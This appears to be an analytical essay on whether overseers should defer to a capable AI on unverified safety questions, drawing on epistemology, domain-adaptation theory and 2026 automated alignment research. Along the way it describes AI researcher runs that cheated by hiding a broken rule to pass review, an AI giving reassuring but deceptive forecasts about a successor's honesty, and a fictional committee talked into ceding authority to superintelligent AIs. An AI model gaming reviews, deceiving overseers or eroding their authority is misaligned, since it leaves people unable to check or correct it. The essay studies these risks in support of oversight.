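# Should human overseers defer to a more capable AI outside its demonstrated domain?

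## The question and the argument for deferring

In the theory of knowledge, deference means adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, without checking it. Patients defer to doctors, and this rarely seems strange, because the doctor has a record in medicine and the patient has a medical question. Deference is harder to judge when an AI system outperforms its overseers on every task where they have checked its work, and they then ask it something in a field where nobody has checked its work. They have to decide whether its general ability is a good enough reason to adopt its answer there.

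Suppose the safety team at an AI company has an AI that is better than every member of the team at mathematics and software, which they know because they can check its proofs and programs. The company wants to change how it trains its next model, and it wants to decide this month. The team asks the AI whether the change will make that model less honest, and the AI says it will not. Nobody has ever checked the AI's answers to questions of this kind, and nobody can verify this one for about a year. Today's honesty tests put a model in short, artificial situations, but the lies that matter would come to light only after the model had done a great deal of real work.

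The team is the overseer, the people who must judge the AI's work and decide whether to act on it. Proofs and programs are checkable tasks, meaning someone can verify the result with reasonable effort. The AI's demonstrated domain is the tasks and conditions in which people have checked it and found it reliable. The honesty forecast belongs to a new domain, but the team is tempted to accept it anyway because of the AI's general capability. General capability is what an AI's scores on many different tasks have in common, and researchers use it to predict the AI's scores on tasks it has not yet tried.

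A team in this position would much rather check the AI's work than trust it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided, for instance by splitting a hard question into parts small enough to verify, or by having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. If such a method worked on the honesty question, the team would have less need to defer, but whether any does is an open question.

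### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Both halves of the case have real counterparts. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He found it working with Anthropic's AI system, Claude. There was no paper, only source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code runs to 17 million lines. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

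No referee could read that, but the proof could be checked without one. One day later, a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds: the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept the proof as valid. One of those checkers verified the whole exported proof in about 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The checks do not explain the proof, as Torres points out, and it may be years before anyone understands it well, but people can accept the theorem without deferring to Claude.

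Safety decisions offer nothing like this. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how a developer might use AI to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. That research would produce an estimate of how likely it is that the next system is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The developer cannot safely test this by putting the system where it could do serious harm, so researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty evaluations and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about the system itself. In most fields, later work corrects such judgments when they are wrong, but here an overoptimistic estimate could lead the developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the mistake.

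AI systems are already doing some of this research, including proposing changes to another model's training that affect its honesty. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers contributed ideas on seven of the ten, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run; the humans received $150. In a further trial, an AI devised training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later released.

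The experiment was manageable because the researchers could use benchmarks to check whether a fix had worked. Chen and colleagues chose which failures to study partly for that reason, and contrast them with research tasks that are hard to supervise. Anthropic's own announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace with AI development, and in the same passage calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The safety team's question is one that benchmarks can't settle.

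### Deference, advice, delegation and authority

Writers on AI use "deferring" for several different things, and an argument for one of them need not support the others.

If the team treats the AI's answer as advice, it adds the answer to its own reasons and may still decide the other way. Perhaps a team member remembers a similar change that went badly, and that memory outweighs the AI's reassurance. If the team defers, it concludes that the change is harmless because the AI concluded so. There are positions in between. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, defend what they call epistemic heed: people should reason for themselves as far as they can while heeding the output of a superintelligence whenever possible. (Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.)

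*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the transfer of responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries. A mathematician can delegate the search for a proof without deferring, by checking the result in Lean. If the safety team accepts the honesty forecast, it defers on a question but delegates almost nothing, because its own staff will still make any change.

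Handing over authority goes further, because the AI then decides what happens. The draft essay *Types of Handoff to AIs* uses "decision-handoff" for any arrangement in which an AI makes the decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves each one but simply follows the AI's recommendations. It compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king has formal authority, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. The essay distinguishes this from "trust-handoff", where people put an AI in a position to do them great harm if it chose to. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase, and could not spot a planted security hole, has made a small trust-handoff.

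Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "defer" in the broadest sense, which is having AIs do virtually all the work of building safer successors and make the strategic decisions as well. The team has a much narrower problem, which is whether to defer to an AI's answer to one question. But narrow deference can grow into the broad kind. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggested adding "epistemic handoff" to its list, to cover a president who makes every decision personally but bases all of them on an AI's briefings.

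### The argument

The case for deferring to the AI about the training change can be set out in five premises.

1. The AI outperforms the overseer wherever anyone has checked its work.
2. This record makes it likely that the AI also outperforms the overseer in the new domain.
3. The AI will apply its ability to the question and report the result honestly.
4. An overseer with good reason to think a source more accurate should adopt that source's answer.
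5. Acting on the answer is better than the alternatives.

If all five hold, the team should accept that the change is harmless and let it go ahead.

Premise 1 is a claim about a record, and a single checked area where the team does better would refute it as worded. The record can also mislead in a less obvious way, if the comparison was unfair. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A team that wants to rely on premise 1 has to check who competed in its own comparisons, under what conditions, and how many attempts each side had.

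The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the step from checked work to unchecked work. Abilities tend to occur together, and measurements of current AI systems bear this out to some degree, which supports the premise. Evidence that the AI's skill depends on the checking itself would weaken it. An AI can practise proofs and programs against an automatic verifier millions of times, but no such verifier exists for forecasts about a future model's honesty. AI systems also write well, though prose has no automatic verifier either. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing reliably, so their feedback still trains the AI in the right direction. Human judgment is systematically flawed on some research tasks, and success at writing is little evidence of success on those. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can directly measure how well ability carries over to a task whose results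 nobody can evaluate.

Premise 2 is also only comparative. Suppose the team would judge 55% of such training changes correctly and the AI 65%. The premise is then true, even though the AI misjudges 35% of the changes. Its higher accuracy is a reason to prefer its guess to the team's, but a poor reason to go ahead with a change if the company would want to be 95% sure.

Premise 3 concerns the AI's behavior rather than its ability. The AI must apply its full ability to the question (getting it to do so is known as elicitation) and report what it has found. Evidence that it held back effort, shaped answers to please, or concealed information would count against the premise. When Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs of their AI researchers, they found cheating in 2.4%, including runs that hid a broken rule to pass an automated review. They could inspect code and transcripts, whereas a one-line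 forecast gives overseers much less to check. An AI that wanted its successor to be dishonest would also give the safety team the same reassuring answer as an honest AI that had investigated and found no problem.

Honest error is a separate problem that falls under premise 2. Bowkis and colleagues expect problems even without deliberate sabotage, because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI could therefore report sincerely and still be wrong where the team is least able to tell.

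The argument requires both premises to be true, so it warrants less confidence than either premise alone. A team that is 80% sure the AI is the better judge here, and 80% sure it would answer honestly if it is, should be only 64% sure of both.

Premise 4 is a rule about what to believe. Its usual support is the track-record argument, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict risks making you less accurate than simply taking the verdict. A case in which the overseer knows something relevant that the source has not considered would count against the rule. Lange rejects the strict version and holds that people should defer to a proven AI by default but withhold or revisit deference under certain conditions, such as when the question lies outside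 the domain in which people have validated the AI. By that standard, the safety team should not simply defer. A defender of the argument for deferring has to reply that general capability can substitute for validation, so the argument again depends on premise 2.

Someone could accept everything so far and still reject premise 5, because believing an answer doesn't require acting on it. The team might think the AI is probably right and still drop the change, delay it, or try it first on a small model kept inside the company. How good these options are depends on how much harm waiting would do and on whether the company could undo a mistake. Undoing one may be hard, because in the kind of programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. A model that came out slightly less honest would therefore help assess its successor.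 But keeping the present training method also has risks, because it may have faults that the change would cure, and the team cannot verify that either.

### Whether people can defer selectively

The argument applies to one question at a time, but a safety team handles hundreds of questions. A policy of deferring only where the premises hold is useful only if people can follow it.

There are reasons to doubt that they can. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, instead of checking carefully. In the running case, the honesty forecast would appear in the same window and the same assured prose as the proofs that turned out to be right, and nothing would mark where the demonstrated domain ends. Lange points out that AI systems typically do not hesitate or show self-doubt when out of their depth, as a human expert might.

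Overseers may also come to defer out of habit. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a programmer who has stopped making design decisions and accepts whatever the AI suggests unless it is absurd enough to reject within two seconds. It also describes a fictional committee in 2028 that has formal power over a group of superintelligent AIs. Every time the committee objected, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong, and it was persuaded. Eventually it stopped objecting, though its members never decided to hand over their authority.

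If real teams behave like that, showing that the five premises sometimes hold is not enough to justify a policy of deferring when the five premises hold. We have to judge the policy by how people would apply it, including the times they defer when they should not. A cruder rule, such as never acting on an unchecked answer about the safety of the next model, would reject some good answers but might still work better.

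## What counts as a demonstrated domain

A team that follows Lange's advice and defers only inside the AI's demonstrated domain has to know where that domain ends. Subject labels are a crude way to draw the boundary, even for human experts. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne instead distinguishes fields by their questions and by the evidence and skills needed to answer them. By subject alone, the honesty forecast looks fairly safe, because the AI writes training code every day and the question is about training.

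### Ways a domain can be new

People can change how they check answers while the subject stays the same. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the effect of changing only the check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took AI-written fixes for real problems in three open-source software projects. All the fixes had passed a benchmark's automated tests. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into those projects, reviewed them without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted). On average, the AI models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated one. Some rejections were about style, but some of the code did not solve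 the problem. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so METR does not call the gap a fundamental limit on their ability.

Length matters because success tends to fall as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails about half of all ten-hour tasks, even if it rarely fails at ten-minute ones. In the honesty forecast, the AI may need only an afternoon to answer, which is within the range the team has tested. But the answer covers a year of the next model's work, and a small mistake about the first week could grow over the rest.

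Slow feedback weakens both the AI's training and the team's evidence. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A team that asked its AI for one honesty forecast a month would wait a year for the first result, and the company would probably have replaced the AI by then.

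The record may also come from a setting where nobody was trying to mislead the AI, such as proving theorems. Evidence about a training change, by contrast, might come from people or models with something to hide. A manager who wants approval could pass on only the favourable results, or an experimental model could behave honestly because it recognizes a test. An AI that had never had to detect such deception could reason well from misleading evidence and get the wrong answer.

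The verdict also depends on values. If the change made the next model tell fewer outright lies but leave out more unwelcome facts, someone would have to decide which matters more before calling it "less honest", so the team could accept all of the AI's predictions and still reject its verdict. Checking proofs and programs gives the team no evidence about how the AI makes such decisions.

So the forecast is close to the AI's tested work in subject and far from it in almost every other respect.

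### One record, several success rates

These differences affect which past answers the team should count. Suppose the team has checked 2,000 of the AI's answers and 1,900 were right.

| Answers the team counts | Checked | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Questions about machine learning | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Forecasts of what a training change will do | 40 | 24 | 60% |
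| Forecasts of scores on short honesty tests | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Forecasts of honesty over a year of real work | 0 | 0 | unknown |

All five rows describe the same AI. A single case belongs to many classes with different success rates, so the estimate depends on the choice of class. This is called the reference class problem. If the company wants to be 95% sure before it goes ahead, the first row seems to justify the change, but the third clearly does not.

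The overall rate is high because nearly all the tasks were something other than training forecasts. Even if the AI had got all 40 forecasts wrong, it would still have been right on about 94% of all tasks.

Narrow classes contain few answers, so the team shouldn't always use the narrowest one. With 24 right out of 40, a standard 95% interval for the long-run rate runs from about 45% to 74%. With four out of five, it runs from about 38% to 96%, so the team can't conclude that the AI is better at forecasting honesty scores than at forecasting other effects of training. The class that fits the question best is empty. I'd start from the 60%, because those 40 forecasts share the features most likely to affect accuracy. I'd treat it as optimistic, because their results came in sooner and were easier to check.

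Statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. A team that handles hundreds of questions could learn how often its way of choosing classes misleads it, but it still would not know the AI's chance of being right about this training change.

### What learning theory can guarantee

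Machine-learning researchers study a formal version of the team's problem under the name domain adaptation. A system learns from questions with known answers and must then answer questions from somewhere else. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution of questions together with a function that gives the right answers. Call the tested domain S, for source, and the new one T, for target. For yes-or-no questions, they prove that every answering rule in the class a system can learn satisfies this bound:

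> error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error on S is the share of questions in the tested domain that the rule gets wrong, which is 5% for an AI with a 95% record.

The middle term measures how differently the two sets of questions behave for rules of this class. Take any two rules and find how often they disagree with each other on questions from S, then on questions from T. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules produces. Nobody needs the right answers to estimate it, because it only compares rules with one another. Researchers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source questions from target questions. (An estimate from samples adds a further term to the bound, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

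The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on S and error on T that any single rule in the class achieves.

The proof compares the AI's rule with that best rule. On S, the two disagree at most as often as the sum of their error rates. Their disagreement rate on T can exceed the rate on S by at most ½ d. The AI's error on T is at most the disagreement rate on T plus the best rule's error on T, and combining these limits gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, a gap of 10 points and a λ of 2%, the AI is wrong on at most 17% of the new questions. If λ is 40%, the bound rises to 55%, which is too high to give any assurance.

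The team can count errors on S, and it can estimate d by collecting honesty questions without answers. But λ includes the best rule's error on T, which the team can't estimate without checked answers from T. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a related bound with a corresponding term that the researchers "cannot control or estimate", so they suppose that it is low and neglect it. A team that defers because the new question looks like the old ones also assumes that λ is low.

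Making two domains look alike does not guarantee that a rule that works in one will work in the other. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each question is a number and the answer is yes or no. In the source domain, the numbers run from −1 to 0, and the right answer is yes above −½. In the target domain, they run from 1 to 2, and the right answer is yes below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both. Now add 1 to every source number and subtract 1 from every target number. Both sets then run from 0 to 1 and look identical, but the right answer is yes above ½ in the source and yes below ½ in the target. Any rule's error rates on the two sets now add up to 100%, so a rule that is perfect on the source is wrong about everything in the target.

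A team could do something similar by describing its questions too coarsely. The answer to "Will this change reduce lying?" might be yes in short tests but no over a year of work, if the change teaches a model to lie only when nobody is likely to notice.

A very capable AI's ability to represent a rule that works in both domains is not enough to justify deference. That ability would make λ small, but a richer class of rules also contains more pairs that agree in one domain and disagree in the other, which raises d. If the class contains every possible rule and the two domains share no questions, ½ d reaches 100% and the bound allows any error rate.

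*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that without checked answers from the new domain, no learning method can guarantee success there unless the new questions are similar to the training questions and some single rule has low error on both. It isn't enough to assume that each question would have the same right answer in either domain.

None of this gives a numerical bound for a current AI answering in prose, because the bound covers yes-or-no questions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Someone who picks questions to trick the AI also breaks the assumption of random draws. But the bound does show that even with a good record and a familiar-looking question, much uncertainty remains about whether the AI will answer correctly.

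### Whether a test measures the ability in its name

The team's record comes with labels such as "mathematical reasoning", which may describe a broader ability than the test measured. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate the phenomenon from the task and the scoring metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer.

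A benchmark score can accurately measure performance on a task but mislead about the broader ability the task is meant to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Good results on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, though that is also mathematics. Their review of 445 benchmarks found that just over half came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Alignment benchmarks often had the further problem of targeting concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness.

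Psychologists have looked for such evidence in patterns of scores since the 1950s, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their approach to AI. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together (convergent validity). The scores should also be distinguishable from scores for other abilities (discriminant validity).

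The safety team treats the AI's results in mathematics and software as evidence that it can predict the effects of training, and treats honesty tests as evidence of how the next model will behave at work. Agreement among the honesty tests would be weak support for the second inference, because they all use short, artificial situations and may miss the same problems. To find out whether the scores predict a model's behavior on long tasks, someone has to compare the two.

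### Hard cases

An AI has fixed thousands of bugs, and its company asks it to design a database that customers will depend on for ten years. Both tasks involve software, and tests can show that the database works today. But much of the difficulty is in designing a database that engineers can still modify in year eight, and nothing in the AI's record measures that. I would put writing the individual functions inside the demonstrated domain and designing the database outside it.

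An AI with a record in number theory may be untested in topology. If it only asserts that a topology theorem is true, the team using it has only its general capability to go on. But if it produces a Lean proof that passes the checker, the missing record hardly matters, because the team is no longer deferring to the AI. Someone who knows topology must still confirm that the formal statement means what the team thinks it means, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis.

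A tool can also be used outside its demonstrated domain when the subject and task stay the same. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it internally but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, so "predicting sepsis" was too broad a description of its demonstrated domain.

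### If every question is new

One could object that this standard forbids all deference, because no two questions are identical. The next proof would be as unchecked as the honesty forecast, and a team that required a demonstrated domain would never accept an unchecked answer from anyone.

A demonstrated domain is a range of tasks and conditions, so it can include questions that have not come up before. Ben-David and colleagues describe a spam filter that learns from current users' email and is then given to a new user. Each user receives a different mix of email, but the filter should still help if people generally agree on what spam is.

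A question falls within the demonstrated domain to the extent that it resembles the checked ones in ways that affect accuracy. The day of the week is irrelevant to a proof, but METR's maintainers showed that the method of checking matters for code. Where nobody has measured how much a difference affects accuracy, the team has to estimate it, and it should be less confident the more such differences there are. Its confidence would drop almost not at all for a routine theorem in number theory, and perhaps a little for a bug fix in an unfamiliar programming language. The honesty forecast would lose most of the support that the record seemed to give it.

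Because similarity is a matter of degree, an overseer who likes the AI's answer can find a reason to count the 95% record instead of the 60% one. The team can guard against this by writing down, before it sees the new answer, which past answers it will count.

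## What deference asks of the overseer

Suppose the safety team has reviewed the record it decided to count and concluded that the AI probably predicts the effects of a training change better than the team does. But one member remembers a similar change that made a model evasive, and another has read the new training data and dislikes it. Under Premise 4, the team should adopt the AI's answer anyway. Philosophers who study expertise disagree about what the team should then do with its own reasons. On the preemption view, the AI's answer replaces them, while on the total evidence view, the team weighs the answer together with them, even if it gives the answer most of the weight.

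### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz developed the preemption view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. In one of her examples, a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver is still in a hurry but does not weigh that against the law.

Raz's argument for this, which Lackey quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), starts from a range of questions on which someone else is wrong less often than you are. If you make up your own mind first and then add some weight to the other person's side whenever you disagree, your error rate falls to theirs only in the cases where the extra weight changes your answer. In the other cases you keep making mistakes at your old rate, so you can match their error rate across the whole range only by letting their judgment settle every case.

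Suppose, for instance, that the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the team on 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of the questions, with the AI right on 27% of all questions and the team right on 7%. If the team always sides with the AI, it scores 90%. If it keeps its own answer in half the disagreements, with no skill at picking which ones, it scores 80%.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats and people predict whether a light will flash green or red. The light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, as if matching the odds, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time. She concludes that once you have identified an expert, you should follow the expert every time.

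### Lackey, Jäger and Dormandy against preemption

Lackey points out that you can follow an expert every time without replacing your own reasons with the expert's answer. The team could treat the AI's answer as evidence strong enough to always outweigh the team's own reasons, and the team would have exactly the same record as if it had replaced them.

She also thinks that always following the expert is worse than following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong, or even when what the expert says is highly doubtful. Suppose the AI is right 74% of the time and the team 70%, but on one question in five the team has nearly decisive evidence and is right 95% of the time. If the team can tell which questions those are, and the AI does no better on them than elsewhere, the team should answer them itself and leave the rest to the AI. Together they would then be right about 78% of the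 time, more often than either would be alone.

A defender of preemption can reply that the AI was never the better source on those questions, so it had no authority on them. That is fair, but finding out where the AI's authority stops requires consulting the team's own evidence, which looks a lot like weighing. Absurd advice raises the same problem. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and she allows you to stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey asks how the advice could strike you as absurd if everything you know about pills no longer counts. She also asks what you should do when two authorities contradict each other, since you may not weigh one against the other.

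She also objects that someone who has relied on an authority for years has had no reason to collect evidence or listen to critics, and so has little to fall back on if the authority turns out to be bad. A safety team that stopped making its own forecasts would be in this position if it found a serious error in the AI's forecasts.

Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) focuses on cases where the two parties already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. If the team had worked out for itself that the change was harmless, preemption would require the team to set that reasoning aside and believe the conclusion only because the AI does. According to Lange, Katherine Dormandy raises a similar objection, that people who abandon their own grounds for a belief may end up worse off than they started.

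### A narrower case for preemption

In *Epistemic Authority*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption without relying on track records. They start from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that a piece of evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. If a row of objects looks red to you and a trustworthy colleague mentions that they are under a red lamp, their appearance is no longer evidence that they are red. Looking again won't help, however vivid the red is. They argue that learning an expert's opinion has a similar effect, because it gives you reason to believe that someone better at evaluating your evidence has already done so.

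In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had such experience too and took it into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and departs from what she herself regards as the best assessment of it.

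This also offers an answer to Lackey's question about absurd advice. Reasons that no longer count stay in your mind, so they can still make a claim feel outrageous. On Grundmann's view, that feeling doesn't justify rejecting the claim. A beginner in logic may find an argument obviously invalid and still be right to accept the instructor's word that it is valid. Unlike Zagzebski, Grundmann thinks you need reasons from outside an expert's domain to reject the expert's claim.

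Grundmann sets limits on the argument. Your own reasons still count if you have reason to think that the expert lacks some of your evidence, that the question lies outside the expert's field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. He considers such cases atypical for a layperson facing an expert, but they are normal for the safety team. The AI may never have seen a record of the change that the team member remembers, the question is in a new domain, and there may be several reasonable views on whether a model that withholds unwelcome facts is being dishonest. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, also defends only a restricted version of preemption, though one that leaves few occasions for disagreeing with an authority.

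The more careful defenders of preemption would not tell the team to discard its own reasons when judging the honesty forecast, so the two camps are closer on that forecast than their slogans suggest.

### Lange's account of deference to AI

Lange applies this debate to machines. He uses Jäger's definition of epistemic authority, under which a source is an authority only for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time and for a particular goal, such as forming true beliefs. The source must be in a substantially better position than that person and be able and prepared to help, and the person must correctly believe this. Some philosophers would also require an authority to have beliefs of its own. Lange doesn't, so he thinks some AI systems may qualify, and he calls them artificial epistemic authorities.

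He then argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. Any expert may overlook something that a layperson knows, but users who see an opaque system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already considered their reasons, and so never raise them. Lackey worries that preemption can trap people in communities with bad authorities. AI systems can trap people less visibly, by shaping what they read. Lange also thinks that a doctor who defers to a colleague can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasoning, while a doctor who defers to an unexplained AI diagnosis gives up their own reasons and gets none in return.

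That last point applies more to an image classifier than to a language model, which will explain its answer at any length. The explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer, but the team can at least check it for mistakes.

Lange's default of deferring to a proven AI is his version of the total evidence view. The user withholds or revisits deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI;
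- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Two of these, the domain and the unconsidered reasons, closely match Grundmann's limits on preemption. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. His nearest examples are narrow medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

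The domain condition would settle the safety team's case, but Lange mostly builds it into his definition of authority instead of arguing for it. If an AI can only be an authority in a domain, it follows that it has no authority outside that domain. Lange does insist that authority must rest on demonstrated reliability, but he doesn't say how broad a range of tasks a demonstration covers, or why other kinds of evidence could never replace validation.

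Validation matters because it is evidence of accuracy. I think general capability is too, so it should also count in favor of deferring. A strong mathematician who moves into an unfamiliar branch of mathematics deserves more trust there than a random passer-by. I therefore think the domain condition should reduce the weight the team gives the AI's judgment rather than rule out deference. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the AI's ability is to carry over.

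### Combining two judgments

A small calculation shows how much depends on that likelihood. The team is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions about training changes. The AI is right on 90% of them if its ability transfers to these questions and 50% if it doesn't. The team puts the chance of transfer at 0.6, so the AI's average accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. Errors are again independent, whether or not the ability transfers.

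When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI alone is right on 0.74 × 0.30 = 22.2% of questions, and the team alone is right on 0.26 × 0.70 = 18.2%. So they disagree on 40.4% of questions, and the AI is right in about 55% of those (22.2/40.4). The same method gives the other rows below.

| Team's accuracy | Chance of transfer | AI's average accuracy | AI right, if they disagree | Both right, if they agree |
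|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 74% | 55% | 87% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 66% | 45% | 82% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 74% | 24% | 96% |

Swapping the two probabilities changes whose answer the team should prefer. The break-even point is a 50% chance of transfer, where the AI's average accuracy is also 70%. The AI is equally accurate in the first and last rows, but the overseer is much more accurate in the last, so deferring in a disagreement there would be a mistake about three times out of four.

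When the overseer is weak, a lower chance of transfer is enough to favor deferring to the AI. If the team were right only 60% of the time, a chance of transfer above 25% would make the AI more reliable than the team, though just above that threshold it would still be wrong nearly 40% of the time.

In the first row, the team always reaches the same answer under preemption as under total evidence, because the AI is more accurate on average and the team can't tell when it is more or less reliable than usual. The difference is in how confident the team should be. Under strict preemption, it is 74% confident whatever it thought beforehand. Under total evidence, it is 87% confident when it agrees with the AI and 55% when it doesn't. If the company goes ahead only when it is at least 80% sure, it can never act under preemption, but under total evidence it can make any change that both the team and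 the AI judge harmless. If the company needs to be only 70% sure, it can go ahead under preemption even when the team objects and the real chance of being right is 55%.

Disagreement should also make the team less confident that the ability has transferred. An AI that is right 90% of the time disagrees with the team on 34% of questions, while one that is no better than a coin flip disagrees on 50%. A single disagreement therefore lowers the chance of transfer from 60% to about 50%. The effect is stronger in the example of the 4,000 pills, where one piece of advice is enough to make you doubt the physician.

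All of this assumes that the team and the AI make independent errors, which is unlikely in practice. They may have learned from the same papers, and training on people's approval may have given the AI their blind spots. If the AI is 74% accurate and the team 70%, independent errors would make both wrong on 7.8% of questions. If both are wrong on 20% at the same accuracies, they disagree less often and the AI is right in about 63% of the disagreements, but when they agree they are right only 76% of the time. If both are wrong on about 24%, the AI is right 74% of the time whether the team agrees or not.

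At that point the team's opinion adds nothing to the AI's, and preemption gives the right confidence. This is Sara's situation with Einstein, expressed in error rates. More overlap in their mistakes doesn't change which party is more likely to be right when they disagree, because that depends only on who is more accurate overall. It mainly makes agreement less reassuring. If the team and the AI share most of their mistakes, a team that became 87% confident because the AI confirmed its view would be badly overconfident.

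### When the AI gives a probability

So far the AI has only said yes or no. If it says that it is 90% sure the change is harmless, the team has to decide whether to be 90% sure as well. Haim Gaifman gave a formal account of sources that deserve this treatment, now usually called expert functions. You treat a source as an expert about a claim q if, for every number x,

> your probability for q, given that the source's probability for q is x, equals x.

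Adam Elga added a variant for cases where you know something the source doesn't. You treat the source as a guru, which means you adopt the probability it would have if it also knew what you know. The team might do this just by telling the AI about the earlier change and asking again, but that helps only if the AI is good at judging what the new information means.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that you can't match a source's probabilities exactly if the source might be modest, meaning less than certain that its own probabilities are the ones to trust. If you learn what the source's probabilities are, you know something about it that a modest source doesn't, so you can't simply copy them. The paper's weaker condition, Total Trust, only concerns thresholds. For a yes-or-no claim, if you learn that the source's probability is at least x, yours should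 be at least x, and if you learn that it is at most x, yours should be at most x.

One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 100% to a quarter of the claims, 60% to half of them and 0% to the rest. The claims at 100% are all true and those at 0% are all false, but only half of those at 60% are true. The AI is not an expert function, because you should put the 60% claims at 50%. Yet it passes the weaker test, because two thirds of the claims it puts at 60% or more are true, compared with one third of those it puts at 60% or less. If you otherwise had no idea which claims were true, you would do better to let the AI's probabilities decide any bet on them than to decide yourself.

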